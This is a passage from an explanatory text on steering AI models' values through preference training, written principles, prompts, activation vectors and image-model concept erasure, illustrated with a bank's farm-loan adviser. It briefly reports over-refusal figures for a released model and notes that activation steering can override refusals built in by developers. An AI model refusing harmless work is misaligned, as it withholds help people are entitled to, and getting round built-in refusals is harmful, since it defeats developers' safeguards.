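The first part is the average reward of the model's answers, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. The divergence D is the average of ln(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. The penalty keeps the model from losing everything else it has learned as training raises the reward.

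The best possible solution is the steering formula from earlier in a slightly different form:

π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model can give only two answers. The first, a plan with a sole owner, has a probability of 0.8 and a reward of 0. The second, a plan that consults the family, has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1. At β = 1, the second answer's weight becomes 0.2 × e, or about 0.54, while the first answer's weight stays at 0.8. Dividing by their total gives the second answer a probability of about 0.40. At β = 0.5, its weight is 0.2 × e², or about 1.48, and its probability rises to about 0.65.

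The model doesn't switch completely to the better answer because the penalty would outweigh the extra reward. At β = 1, the unchanged model scores 0.20 on the objective and the solution scores about 0.30. Always giving the better answer earns the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 1.61, for a score of −0.61.

A small β can turn a slight majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer plans with a sole owner. A reward gap of about 0.2 predicts this split. If the model starts out evenly divided and β is 1, it gives such plans 55% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.05, it gives them about 98% of the time, so the view of the other 45% of raters almost disappears without anyone deciding that it is wrong.

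Preference training doesn't always move values this far. In Bhatia and colleagues' study, training on standard preference pairs mostly had little effect, although one method raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.27. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took the same position and differed in length, tone or style, so the model could learn little about values from them.

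To test this explanation, the researchers wrote their own pairs of answers for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. They marked the supporting answer as better and compared three training methods on a small Llama model. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 0.53, and SimPO, a related method, raised it by 0.15. Proximal policy optimisation, the standard way to maximise the objective above, did not change it, probably because of the penalty. With a smaller β, this method moved the model further.

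Direct preference optimisation moved the model only partway towards opposition when the researchers marked the opposing answer as better, because the earlier fine-tuning had made opposition unlikely. So the bank shouldn't expect ratings alone to reverse a tendency. It would need pairs of answers that differ in the value it cares about, such as two equally polished plans, only one of which involves consulting the family, and it should choose its example answers carefully first.

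### Training on written principles

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. Brazilek and Tidmarsh summarise it as a method that uses feedback from AI to shape a model's behaviour according to specified principles. In the original version, a model criticises its own draft answers in light of a principle and rewrites them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. A model then picks the better answer in each pair according to the same principles, and its choices replace human ratings in the reward.

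If the bank's principle were "Respect the family's role in decisions about land", the judging model would probably prefer a plan with a family meeting before the mortgage to one with the meeting afterwards. Written principles therefore still reach the weights through examples and rewards, but the judging model can make thousands of judgements from a few sentences.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method for training on such documents, teaches a model the text of written policies and trains it to reason about the relevant ones before it answers. A model trained this way might recall a rule about respecting local law, identify that the plan involves a wetland, and conclude that it should mention the permit. Developers can use similar methods to train for legal compliance more generally.

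Tice and colleagues used neither method in their own post-training, although they describe both as common at the leading developers. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect of pre-training text would remain in a commercial model. Publishing a document also doesn't prove that the model follows it.

The model also has to interpret its principles, as the take-home exam example showed. To work out what respecting the family means for a particular plan, it has to respond to what the customer says, and preference training can damage that ability.

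### How training toward one view hides the others

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish two effects. "Default collapse" means that when a prompt names no perspective, nearly all the model's answers express the same one. "Steerability loss" means that the model stops adopting another perspective when the user explicitly asks for it. A developer might want a narrow default. For example, a recipe assistant can reasonably suggest meat by default, as long as it changes its suggestions once told that the user is vegan.

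The researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each offering two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of one of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One dimension, for example, runs from collectivism to individualism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward each end of each dimension, for twelve training runs per model. To see whether the effects would spread, they kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the remaining questions.

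At regular points during training, they tested the model's default, its steerability and its recognition of perspectives. To test the default, they asked the question without naming a perspective. To test steerability, they told the model to follow a principle describing one end of the dimension, then one describing the opposite end. To test recognition, they described a perspective and asked only which of the two actions expressed it. A model passed a steerability or recognition question only if it answered correctly for both ends.

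After fine-tuning on examples, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data, even when they had originally leaned the other way. They also did so on questions about work and family, which the training had never mentioned, and when answering in their own words, although they had trained only on multiple-choice questions. This matters for survey-based training because it shows that training in a narrow format can change answers in a broader one.

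The models became less steerable as training continued. At first they followed either perspective well, but they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the prompt. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation had the same effect, and a weaker penalty for diverging from the starting model made it worse. The decline came later in free-form answers. Some models that no longer chose the opposing action could still argue for it, but they lost this ability too with more training.

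A model might ignore an instruction because it no longer connects the described perspective with the right action, or because it makes the connection but still gives the trained answer. The recognition test helps to distinguish these two causes. Most failures were of the first kind, and models that failed to recognise which action fitted which perspective rarely followed the instruction. In a smaller set of cases, the model recognised the right action but didn't choose it.

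This is a stronger reason to worry about one-sided training than a skewed default is. If the bank trained its adviser to always recommend family ownership, a customer with no family in the business might not get a suitable plan even after explaining her situation.

However, the experiment was deliberately extreme. It trained models on one value at a time, with every example on the same side, while commercial post-training mixes many aims. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished commercial product when the experiment began, and it was highly steerable, so ordinary post-training doesn't have to destroy steerability, at least on questions as clear as these. The study shows what happens as one-sided training increases, but it doesn't establish how much of that training today's models have had.

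### Restoring access to other views

Dierking and colleagues tried to reverse the damage with "recognition tuning". They fine-tuned the Llama models from the end of training, when steerability and recognition were both near zero, on the recognition questions with the correct answers. After a few updates, both measures rose above 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept the default they had learned.

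If this works more widely, a developer could choose a strong default without giving up the ability to adapt. The researchers caution, however, that the recognition and steerability prompts had similar wording, so the models may have transferred a skill between two closely related tasks. A harder test would be a conversation in which the customer never states a principle and only mentions that her uncles farm part of the land.

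Recognition tuning leaves the narrow default in place. To change the default itself, Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the reward objective. The developer specifies a target *q*, the share of answers that should express each perspective. If *p* is the share that the model actually produces, training maximises

E[*r*(*x*,*y*)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀) − λ · D(*p* ‖ *q*),

where a larger λ pulls the model's mix of perspectives closer to the target. In the ideal solution, the share of each perspective *s* is

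*p*(*s*) ∝ *p*₀(*s*)^(1−α) · *q*(*s*)^α, with α = λ/(λ + β),

where *p*₀ is the share that ordinary reward training would produce.

Suppose that after ordinary training, a model proposes a sole owner in 95% of plans and family ownership in 5%, and the developer wants half of each. If λ equals β, then α is 0.5 and the share of family plans rises to about 19%. If λ is nine times β, then α is 0.9 and the share is about 43%. The relative odds of plans within each group stay the same, so the best-scoring family plans are still the most likely family plans.

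The practical version, "stance-distribution matching", uses one language model to decide whether a prompt involves the chosen dimension and another to rate the stance of each answer. It compares the target with the mix of stances across all relevant prompts, because estimating the mix for each prompt separately would take too many samples. In two preliminary trials, the method pushed a Llama model toward one end of the rewarded dimension while bringing its answers on a different dimension closer to the target. The trials didn't test whether the model remained steerable.

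The method also leaves the choice of *q* to the developer. A mix of plans that is good across all customers can still be bad for each of them. If half of the bank's customers want family ownership and half of its plans assume it, every plan could go to the wrong person.

### How these failures show up in tests

A single score can hide most of these problems, so a tester has to look for each failure separately. For example, two versions of the bank's adviser might both recommend sole ownership by default, but only one might change the plan when a customer says that her relatives share the land.

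| Failure | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The examples teach an unintended stance | Compare answers before and after fine-tuning on topics the examples weren't meant to cover | Stances shift on those topics |
| The model learns only the format | Train on multiple-choice questions, then request complete plans | Questionnaire answers change but plans don't |
| The preference pairs contain no contrast in values | Rate the stance of the preferred and rejected answers | Both take the same position |
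| Default collapse | Ask many times without naming a perspective | Nearly all answers take one side |
| Steerability loss | Describe opposite perspectives and ask the model to follow each | The answer stays the same |
| Recognition failure | Ask which of two answers fits each perspective | The model can't match both correctly |
| Later training removes the value | Repeat the test after ordinary fine-tuning | The score falls back toward that of an untreated model |
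| Excessive caution | Pair harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them | The model declines both |

To measure caution, some developers now report how a model responds to both harmful and harmless requests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a large model with published weights, states that the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The first figure alone would not show that the model fails to comply with 18.5% of harmless requests, which might make it less useful to customers.

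The bank would also have to repeat the tests whenever it moved to a newer model, because its fine-tuning changes one set of weights and a new release has different ones.

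## Steering a trained language model with prompts and activation vectors

A system prompt is text, so a company can reuse it with a newer model without training anything. Companies that rent access to somebody else's model often have no other way to change the model's values. Those that hold the weights can also add a steering vector to the model's internal state. Neither method changes the weights, so removing the prompt or the vector restores the original model.

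### Writing values into the prompt

A system prompt *s* changes the text from which the model calculates its probabilities, so the model draws its answer from π(*y*|*s*,*x*) instead of π(*y*|*x*). If the prompt states that relatives hold land together, plans that mention relatives become more likely.

The simplest cultural prompt names a country. In Luther and Brown's survey, such prompts moved the models closer to some countries and further from France. A longer prompt can state the values themselves. Balaji, Nema and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Encoding Values* with seven constitutions of about the same length, each containing ten principles. Five expressed a moral outlook: intersectional feminism, ecological justice, Indigenous sovereignty, universal human rights, and Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy that understands a person through relationships with others. The sixth was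 neutral, and the seventh was a placebo built from random adjectives.

The researchers asked four models 100 questions under each constitution, which produced 2,800 answers. The questions covered everyday advice, policy, moral dilemmas and rewriting tasks. The moral constitutions consistently brought answers closer to the writings associated with each outlook. They also raised an AI judge's combined score for authenticity, helpfulness and safety, without making answers more toxic. The placebo brought no such improvement. The effects appeared in all four models and were strongest on morally charged tasks.

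The placebo's failure suggests that the principles themselves changed the answers, not just the presence of a long preamble. But two of the study's four measures compare an answer's language with the outlook's own texts or vocabulary. A model could score well on both by writing about "community" and "stewardship" while still proposing to drain the wetland. The study also collected only one answer for each combination of question, model and constitution, 2,800 in total, so it can't show how much the advice varies when two users ask the same question.

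### Letting a program write the prompt

A developer can have a program search for the prompt wording that works best instead of rewording the prompt by hand. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, did this for five models with published weights. They used ten survey questions to place each model on the Inglehart-Welzel map, and measured its straight-line distance to each country's population. Their hand-written prompt was "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name.

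For the automatic version they used DSPy, a software framework for optimising prompts. A second language model proposes instructions, the target model answers the survey under each one, and the program looks for the instruction θ that minimises the average distance:

θ* = the θ with the smallest value of (1/*n*) · Σ *d*(*c*,θ),

where *d*(*c*,θ) is the distance to country *c* and *n* is the number of countries.

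The researchers compared two search methods. COPRO repeatedly rewrites its best instruction so far, while MIPROv2 tries a wider variety of instructions and can add sample answers to the prompt. They ran each method once with a proposal model of one billion weights and once with one of 120 billion. They optimised on 80% of the countries and tested on the rest, rotating the groups so that each country was used for testing. The table gives average distances.

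| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | MIPROv2, large proposal model | The three other set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 | 1.02 to 1.50 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 1.16 to 1.30 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 | 2.18 to 2.40 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 1.70 to 1.84 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.77 to 2.02 |

MIPROv2 with the large proposal model gave the best result on four of the five models. On Llama 3.3, the one-line prompt beat every optimised one. The other set-ups clearly helped only Llama 4, and on the remaining models they did about as well as the hand-written prompt or worse. An automatic search therefore does not guarantee a better prompt, especially if the developer uses a smaller model to propose the wording.

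The effect of the prompts also varied widely between countries. With the larger GPT-OSS model, the optimised prompt cut the distance to Jordan by 4.29 but the distance to the United States by only 0.14. Some prompts reduced the average distance but increased the distance to particular countries.

A more basic weakness is that the search scores prompts on the same task as the test, giving short English answers to ten survey questions. Testing on new countries shows that a prompt transfers between countries, but not that it also works for writing a business plan. Eren and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests on longer documents. The bank could avoid much of the problem by choosing a different objective for the search, such as the share of draft plans that mention the permit.

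### Building a steering vector

With access to the weights, a developer can act on the model's activations directly. The first step is to collect pairs of texts that differ in the value of interest and as little else as possible. The bank might write up the same farm loan twice, once with the owner consulting the family and once with the owner deciding alone. It then runs the texts through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer and averages them for each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives the steering vector *v*. While the model answers a customer, the program replaces the activations *h* at that layer with

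*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength.

Suppose the layer had only two activations instead of a thousand or more, and the bank used two pairs of texts. All the numbers here are invented.

| | First pair | Second pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner consults the family | (3, 2) | (5, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Owner decides alone | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |

The vector is (4, 3) − (2, 2) = (2, 1). If a customer's request produces the activations (1, 2), steering with α = 0.5 changes them to (2, 2.5).

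Suppose that the later layers use σ(*h*₁ − 2) to turn the first activation into the probability that the model writes a plan that consults the family. Without steering, the probability is σ(−1), or about 27%. With α at 0.5 it is 50%, and with α at 1 it is about 73%. A negative α lowers the probability, to about 12% at −0.5.

Subtraction cancels out what the two sets of texts have in common, such as the farm and the loan, but leaves accidental differences in the vector. If the family plans also happened to be more polite, adding the vector would make answers more polite. In the example, the second activation rises by half as much as the first. If that activation tracked deference to authority, the bank would get more deferential plans without having asked for them.

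### Three hundred dilemmas

Two papers apply this method to cultural values. *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026) reported the project's first results in May 2026, after steering small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma toward the values of India, Vietnam, Mexico and Denmark. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) is an extended version of that work with the same models, countries and steered layers, so the two papers don't count as independent confirmation.

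The researchers replaced survey questions with dilemmas. For example, they replaced a question about how important God is with a dilemma about a company that may swap religious holidays for elective ones, and asked whether the model supported or opposed the change. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the dilemmas, and the researchers chose 600 about family, work and law. They used half to build the vectors and half to test them.

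They don't read the model's written answer. They take the scores *z* that the model assigns to the tokens "A" and "B" just before it answers, and calculate

*P* = exp(*z*₊) / (exp(*z*₊) + exp(*z*₋)),

where *z*₊ belongs to the secular or self-expressive option and *z*₋ to the traditional or survival-oriented one. A *P* of 0.5 means that the model leans neither way. The method gets a number even from a model that would decline to answer in words. When the researchers put the survey questions directly to Llama along with a detailed national profile, it refused 30% of them, and 40% of Qwen's answers stayed at 5 or 6 out of 10 whatever the instruction.

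Khan and colleagues found that forcing a choice can create a preference that disappears once a neutral option is available. Dang and colleagues did check their dilemmas against people, by asking 65 Vietnamese participants to answer both the survey questions and matching dilemmas. The two sets of answers were significantly correlated for six of the ten values, though the correlation for one of these, trust, was negative. The dilemmas therefore seem to capture some of what the survey measures, but a model's choices about trust may not mean what its position on the map implies.

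Steering worked best at four layers in the first half or middle of each model. Qwen and Gemma moved substantially with α at 0.2, while Llama needed 0.4. Raising α above about 0.6 barely moved the models further but made their text less fluent.

The table compares distances to each country's survey position for some of the combinations tested. The short prompt told the model that it was a person born and living in the country. The detailed prompt presented the country's average survey answers as a personal profile. The last column gives the distances when a steering vector was added to the detailed prompt.

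| Model and country | No steering | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, India | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, India | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Llama, India | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Llama, Mexico | 2.65 | 2.80 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| Gemma, Denmark | 2.14 | 1.90 | 1.19 | 1.63 |

The short prompt had little effect, and it moved Llama away from both India and Mexico. Adding a vector to the detailed prompt brought Gemma and Qwen much closer to India than the prompt alone did, but it made Gemma's result for Denmark worse.

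The comparison favours the vector, because the researchers chose α separately for each model and country to minimise this same distance on dilemmas set aside from the training half, but didn't tune the prompts. The detailed profiles may also contain errors. Denmark's profile describes a typical Dane as "Not very happy", although the country usually ranks among the world's happiest, which suggests a mix-up in the survey codes. Tuning the vector could partly compensate for a bad profile, which a prompt alone couldn't do.

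### Moving one value moves another

Ideally, a vector for one cultural dimension would leave the others alone. Dang and colleagues measure how far it falls short with an entanglement ratio:

*E* = |shift on the other axis| / |shift on the intended axis|.

If each activation in the two-number example were a cultural axis, the vector (2, 1) would have a ratio of 0.5. In the experiment, the average ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. So a vector meant to move Gemma one unit from survival toward self-expression values also moved it about three-quarters of a unit between traditional and secular values.

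This could cause trouble if the bank steered its adviser toward more deference to elders, because the plans might also become more cautious about outside partners. Respect for authority belongs to one axis of the map and trust in other people to the other.

The researchers note that the two axes correlate at 0.474 across countries in real populations, and suggest that the models mirror this. That probably explains part of the coupling. But if the axes vary by similar amounts across countries, that correlation predicts a shift of about half a unit on the second axis for each unit on the first, and the models shifted by more. They may link these values more strongly than people do, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

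Combining the vector with a detailed prompt reduced Llama's ratio to 0.53 but helped the other models only slightly. The ratio also varied by subject, and for workplace dilemmas it was still at least 0.8 in all three models with the prompt added.

A steering vector can shift a model's answers in opposite directions on different subjects, and these shifts can cancel out in the average. In the project's first version, steering Qwen along the self-expression axis shifted its workplace answers by +0.15 and its legal answers by −0.22. The overall shift was almost zero, so a tester who looked only at that figure would have concluded that the vector did nothing.

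Steering modestly reduced general ability. On 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the vector alone lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points for Llama, 2.7 for Qwen and 4.4 for Gemma. The detailed profile prompt alone lowered Gemma's accuracy by 4.6 points, and the worst combination of prompt and vector lowered it by 7.8.

### Steering toward local content

Culture also shows in what a model writes about. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built vectors to bring local detail into creative writing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active for any given text, and people can often tell what a feature represents. For example, one feature responded to olives and olive oil and was characteristic of Greece,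 Italy, Spain and Turkey.

The researchers ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through each model and kept the features that carried the most information about the country. For each country, they averaged these features and subtracted the average for the other countries. They then converted the result back into activations to get a vector that could be added with strength α, much as in the simpler recipe.

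They then requested creative writing under four conditions: no cultural cue, steering alone, the sentence "I am from" followed by a country's name, and that sentence combined with steering. Two AI judges compared the outputs, and disagreements counted as ties.

With no cultural cue, about 60% of Gemma 2's responses were closest to the United States or the United Kingdom. On the nine-billion-parameter version, steering alone beat the one-sentence prompt alone on faithfulness to the culture in 48% of comparisons and lost in 24%. On rarity, which rewards less familiar cultural details, steering won 53% and lost 17%. Combining the two did better, beating the prompt alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity. The model evidently contained knowledge of these cultures that a short prompt didn't bring out.

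Results varied by country. In 25 faithfulness comparisons for Thailand, steering alone won 19 and lost 3. For Egypt it won 5 and lost 11, and for Israel it won 5 and lost 10. With the sentence added, steering won 13 and lost 5 for Egypt, and won 9 and lost 6 for Israel. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that for Egypt and Israel the model needs an explicit mention to identify the culture before a vector can strengthen it, but they don't know why.

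These win rates probably overstate the advantage of steering. For each country, the researchers picked the smallest α at which steering alone scored higher than the sentence while the text remained fluent. The sentence was also a minimal prompt, far less informative than a profile or a constitution. Rarity is also not clearly desirable, because a story full of unusual customs may resemble ordinary life in a country less than a plain one does. In the bank's case, a plan could also mention local crops and festivals and still assume a sole owner.

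### Adjusting the strength for each token

A fixed α changes every token, including those that have nothing to do with the value. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate that decides how much steering each token gets. If *T*(*h*) is the fully steered state, the model uses

*h*′ = (1 − *g*) · *h* + *g* · *T*(*h*),

where *g* lies between 0 and 1. The gate applies σ to a weighted sum of the activations, as the probe in Anthropic's filters does. It learns its weights from a "source" set of texts that show the unwanted behaviour and a "control" set that steering should leave alone.

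In the bank's example, full steering with α at 1 would change (1, 2) to (3, 3). For a sentence about who owns the land, *g* is 0.9 and the result is (2.8, 2.9). For a sentence about the price of cement, *g* is 0.1 and the result is (1.2, 2.1), close to the original.

The researchers tested the gate on toxic language, with only 32 texts in each set. They compared methods at settings that kept the loss of fluency and general accuracy within fixed limits. On a Qwen model with seven billion weights, toxicity fell from 29.4% to 14.2% with an ordinary difference-of-averages vector and to 9.8% with the gate added. Two smaller models also improved. The gate allowed stronger steering with about the same damage elsewhere, though it didn't improve the vector itself.

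A second experiment showed the damage more clearly. The researchers built a vector to keep a model from mentioning bananas, then gave the model the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. With the ordinary vector, the model drifted into computer programming, but with the gated vector, even at twice the strength, it continued the story.

The gate works only if a simple weighted sum can separate relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. That may be harder for cultural values than for toxicity, because a sentence such as "Sign the mortgage on Monday" contains no obvious sign that family consent matters. If the gate can't separate the two kinds of text, its value stays near the middle of its range and the method behaves much like ordinary steering. This study did not test the method on a cultural dimension.

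### Whether a good prompt does just as well

A well-written prompt might do the same job as activation vectors. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) cites a finding from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, that prompts written by a language model can outperform existing steering methods at making a model bring up a chosen concept. Such prompts are a much stronger baseline than the prompt "I am from Egypt".

The cultural studies don't establish whether prompts or vectors steer a model better. Dang and colleagues tuned their vectors but not their prompts, Khanuja and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt, and Eren and colleagues optimised prompts but tested no vectors. A fair comparison would give both methods the same budget and objective.

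One reply is that the problem lies with the simplest vectors, which are made by averaging the model's activations on two sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. This finds a direction that separates the two sets, but that direction may not control what the model does. Clark instead trains an adapter, a small adjustment to some of the model's weight matrices, with a setting that runs from −1 to +1. The training data are 800 pairs of template sentences that differ only in whether they contain the word "honest" or "dishonest". Clark tests the adapter on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, using a score that rewards changes of answer in the intended direction and penalises changes in the wrong direction or on unrelated questions.

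On a Gemma model with one billion weights, the adapter scored 31.2, compared with 13.0 for a prompt written by a language model, 4.5 for a simple prompt and 0.0 for an ordinary vector. The adapter also scored higher than the model-written prompt on four of five other values, including tradition, but lower on courage.

The headline score overstates the support for steering. Clark devised the score, and the results varied considerably between training runs. The adapter also changed the answers to 47% of the control questions, on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, compared with 13.4% for the simple prompt. Changing the honesty setting of a bank's AI adviser could therefore also change its arithmetic. Larger models were harder to steer with the default settings, and one version of Llama 3.1 remained hard to steer even after further tuning.

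The ordinary vector's score of zero is consistent with the dilemma project's results, because that project counted any shift in probability, while this score counted only answers that changed sides. A vector that raised the chance of "yes" from 27% to 45% would count in the dilemma project but not in this score.

A better argument for steering is that it can work when a model doesn't follow instructions. When Clark told a seven-billion-parameter model to be honest and then to be dishonest, its average score on honesty dilemmas was the same both times, whereas the adapter could both raise and lower the score. A model that has lost steerability in post-training might similarly ignore a request to adopt another culture's perspective, and an internal method would then be worth its drawbacks. But steering also lets someone with access to the weights override a refusal that the developer built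 in for good reason.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Precision | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | System prompt | Minutes to write; extra text in every request | Can state exceptions in words, but the model may ignore them | Stereotyped answers; sometimes lower accuracy |
| Optimised prompt | System prompt and a measurable objective | Many test runs | Better on average, uneven between countries | May suit the test better than the real task |
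| Steering vector | Weights | A set of paired texts; a search for layers and α | Adjustable strength, blunt direction | Moves related values; lowers accuracy by a few points |
| Vector with a gate | Weights | An extra set of control texts | Acts mostly where the gate finds the unwanted behaviour | Depends on how well the gate separates texts |
| Trained adapter | Weights and the means to train | About an hour on a high-end chip per value, for a model with four billion weights | Can move answers that prompts don't | Changed many unrelated answers in testing |

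The bank should almost certainly start with a written prompt, because an instruction like "Mention the permit whenever a plan builds within 50 metres of water" is easy to write but very hard to isolate as a direction in the activations. The same is true of conditional values, such as consulting the family only if relatives share the land.

A vector suits broader tendencies that are hard to put into words or that should vary by degree. If the adviser kept proposing sole ownership despite clear instructions, the bank could keep the prompt and add a vector at low strength, since the combination did better than the prompt alone in most of the cultural tests. The bank would then have to check the adviser's answers to workplace, family and legal questions separately, along with its loan calculations.

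## Steering image generators

Suppose the Ghanaian bank also wants pictures for a brochure, and its first prompt is "a family business beside a wetland". An image generator has to fill in everything the prompt leaves open, such as the house, the clothes and the food on the table. Developers can steer it with vectors, much as they steer a language model, but a lot of the research aims to keep things, especially nudity, out of pictures.

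### From noise to picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to real images, and a network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the system works in the opposite direction:

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers, called embeddings.
2. The program draws pure random noise, usually in a compressed form of the picture called a latent.
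3. The network predicts the noise in the latent, using the embeddings as a guide.
4. The program removes some of the predicted noise and returns to step 3, often 20 to 50 times in all.
5. A decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

At any step, the program can also estimate what the finished picture will look like. If *z* is the current latent, ε the predicted noise, and *a* and *b* the known proportions of picture and noise at that step, the estimate is

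*z*₀ = (*z* − *b*ε) / *a*.

For one number in the latent, with *z* = 1, ε = 0.2, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8, this gives an estimate of 1.4. These estimates become useful early. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) shows celebrities' faces that are already recognisable at step 10 of 50.

In many diffusion models, the prompt affects the picture through cross-attention layers. For each patch of the picture, these layers calculate a list of numbers carrying information from the prompt, so a patch that will become a roof receives different information from one that will become water.

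An autoregressive image model builds a picture from tokens, each predicted from the earlier ones, much as a language model writes a sentence. Infinity, a recent example, predicts the individual bits of each token.

Developers can change the weights or internal activations of either kind of model. They can also change the prompt or its embeddings, as Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) do in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. With a diffusion model, they can also inspect the model's estimate of the final image at each step and adjust the latent before the next step.

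### Erasing a concept from the weights

Developers can erase a concept from an image model's weights in several ways. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) retrains the model to move away from the concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new values for some attention weights directly, without training. MACE trains small add-on matrices. AdvUnlearn combines erasure with training against prompts designed to bring the concept back.

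*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods with its own, which steers activations. The test used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old but widely tested model, and 4,703 prompts, most of which tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector counted exposed body parts in the images.

They then measured general quality on 30,000 ordinary photo captions. FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, and higher is better.

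| Method | Exposed body parts detected | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 646 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| UCE | 182 | 14.07 | 30.85 |
| ESD (stronger version) | 121 | 15.10 | 30.21 |
| MACE | 109 | 13.42 | 29.41 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 17.18 | 28.14 |
| CASteer | 7 | 13.02 | 31.09 |

Among the four erasure methods, AdvUnlearn removed the most nudity but damaged ordinary pictures the most. Two other methods increased the number of nudity detections, so changing the weights doesn't guarantee even the intended effect.

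The total number of detections is also a crude measure of harm, because more than half of the original model's 646 detections were bellies, armpits and feet. A sari often leaves the midriff bare, so a model with a very low total might have become worse at drawing ordinary Indian dress. The quality scores are averages over thousands of everyday captions, so they could easily fail to reflect this.

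Erasure can also damage related concepts. In tests that removed the cartoon dog Snoopy, ESD and a method called Receler also weakened Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob. In a user study, people found Snoopy in none of Receler's pictures, 3.3% of CASteer's and 44.4% of those from SPM, a more cautious erasure method. They judged that the methods that removed Snoopy more thoroughly preserved Mickey less well, ranking SPM best and Receler worst.

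Erasure has the advantage that the change stays in the weights when somebody downloads them. But it may not be permanent, since later research has found that erased concepts can remain dormant in a model and reappear.

### Subtracting a concept during generation

CASteer changes the outputs of the cross-attention layers without changing the model's weights. As with language models, it builds a vector for each layer from pairs of prompts, such as "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach", by subtracting the layer's average output for the second kind of prompt from its average output for the first. It then rescales the result to length 1, which gives the vector *s*.

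During generation, the program estimates how much of the concept is present in each patch by multiplying the patch's output *c* by *s*, number by number, and adding up the results. It then subtracts a matching amount:

*c*′ = *c* − β · max(*s* · *c*, 0) · *s*.

Suppose *s* is (0.6, 0.8) and a patch's output is (2, 1). The amount of the concept present is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With β at 1, the new output is (0.8, −0.6), which contains none of it. Gaintseva and colleagues usually set β to 2, which gives (−0.4, −2.2) and changes the amount from 2 to −2. A patch where the amount is zero or negative doesn't change.

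This measurement makes the method precise. When the researchers instead subtracted a fixed amount from every patch, Snoopy largely remained. Subtracting a fixed amount to remove nudity raised FID to about 55 at the higher strength they tried. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues saw a similar problem in another image model, where an ordinary steering vector changed pictures for unrelated prompts as much as those for related ones.

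CASteer also worked on newer models, reducing detections from 282 to 26 on SDXL and from 91 to 2 on SANA. It was less effective on broader concepts such as hate, violence and self-harm. Across seven such categories, the share of pictures that a classifier judged inappropriate fell only from 48.9% to 25.6%. Hateful content is harder to represent with a single direction than a cartoon dog is, and a contested cultural value would probably be even harder.

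For some models, a developer can turn steering into a form of concept erasure by multiplying a simpler version of the operation into the weights once, so that it adds no computation when the model runs.

### Mapping unsafe states to safe ones

A single vector shifts every internal state in the same direction, but unsafe pictures differ from safe ones in many ways. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) therefore propose Conditioned Activation Transport, which trains a small network, called a transport map, to calculate a different shift for each state.

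A language model wrote 2,300 pairs of similar prompts for them, covering 23 kinds of unsafe content. In one pair, a person grows lettuce in a kitchen or marijuana in a hidden room. If *u* is the activation for the unsafe prompt, *v* the activation for its safe partner and *T* the map, training minimises

‖*v* − *T*(*u*)‖ + λ‖*v* − *T*(*v*)‖.

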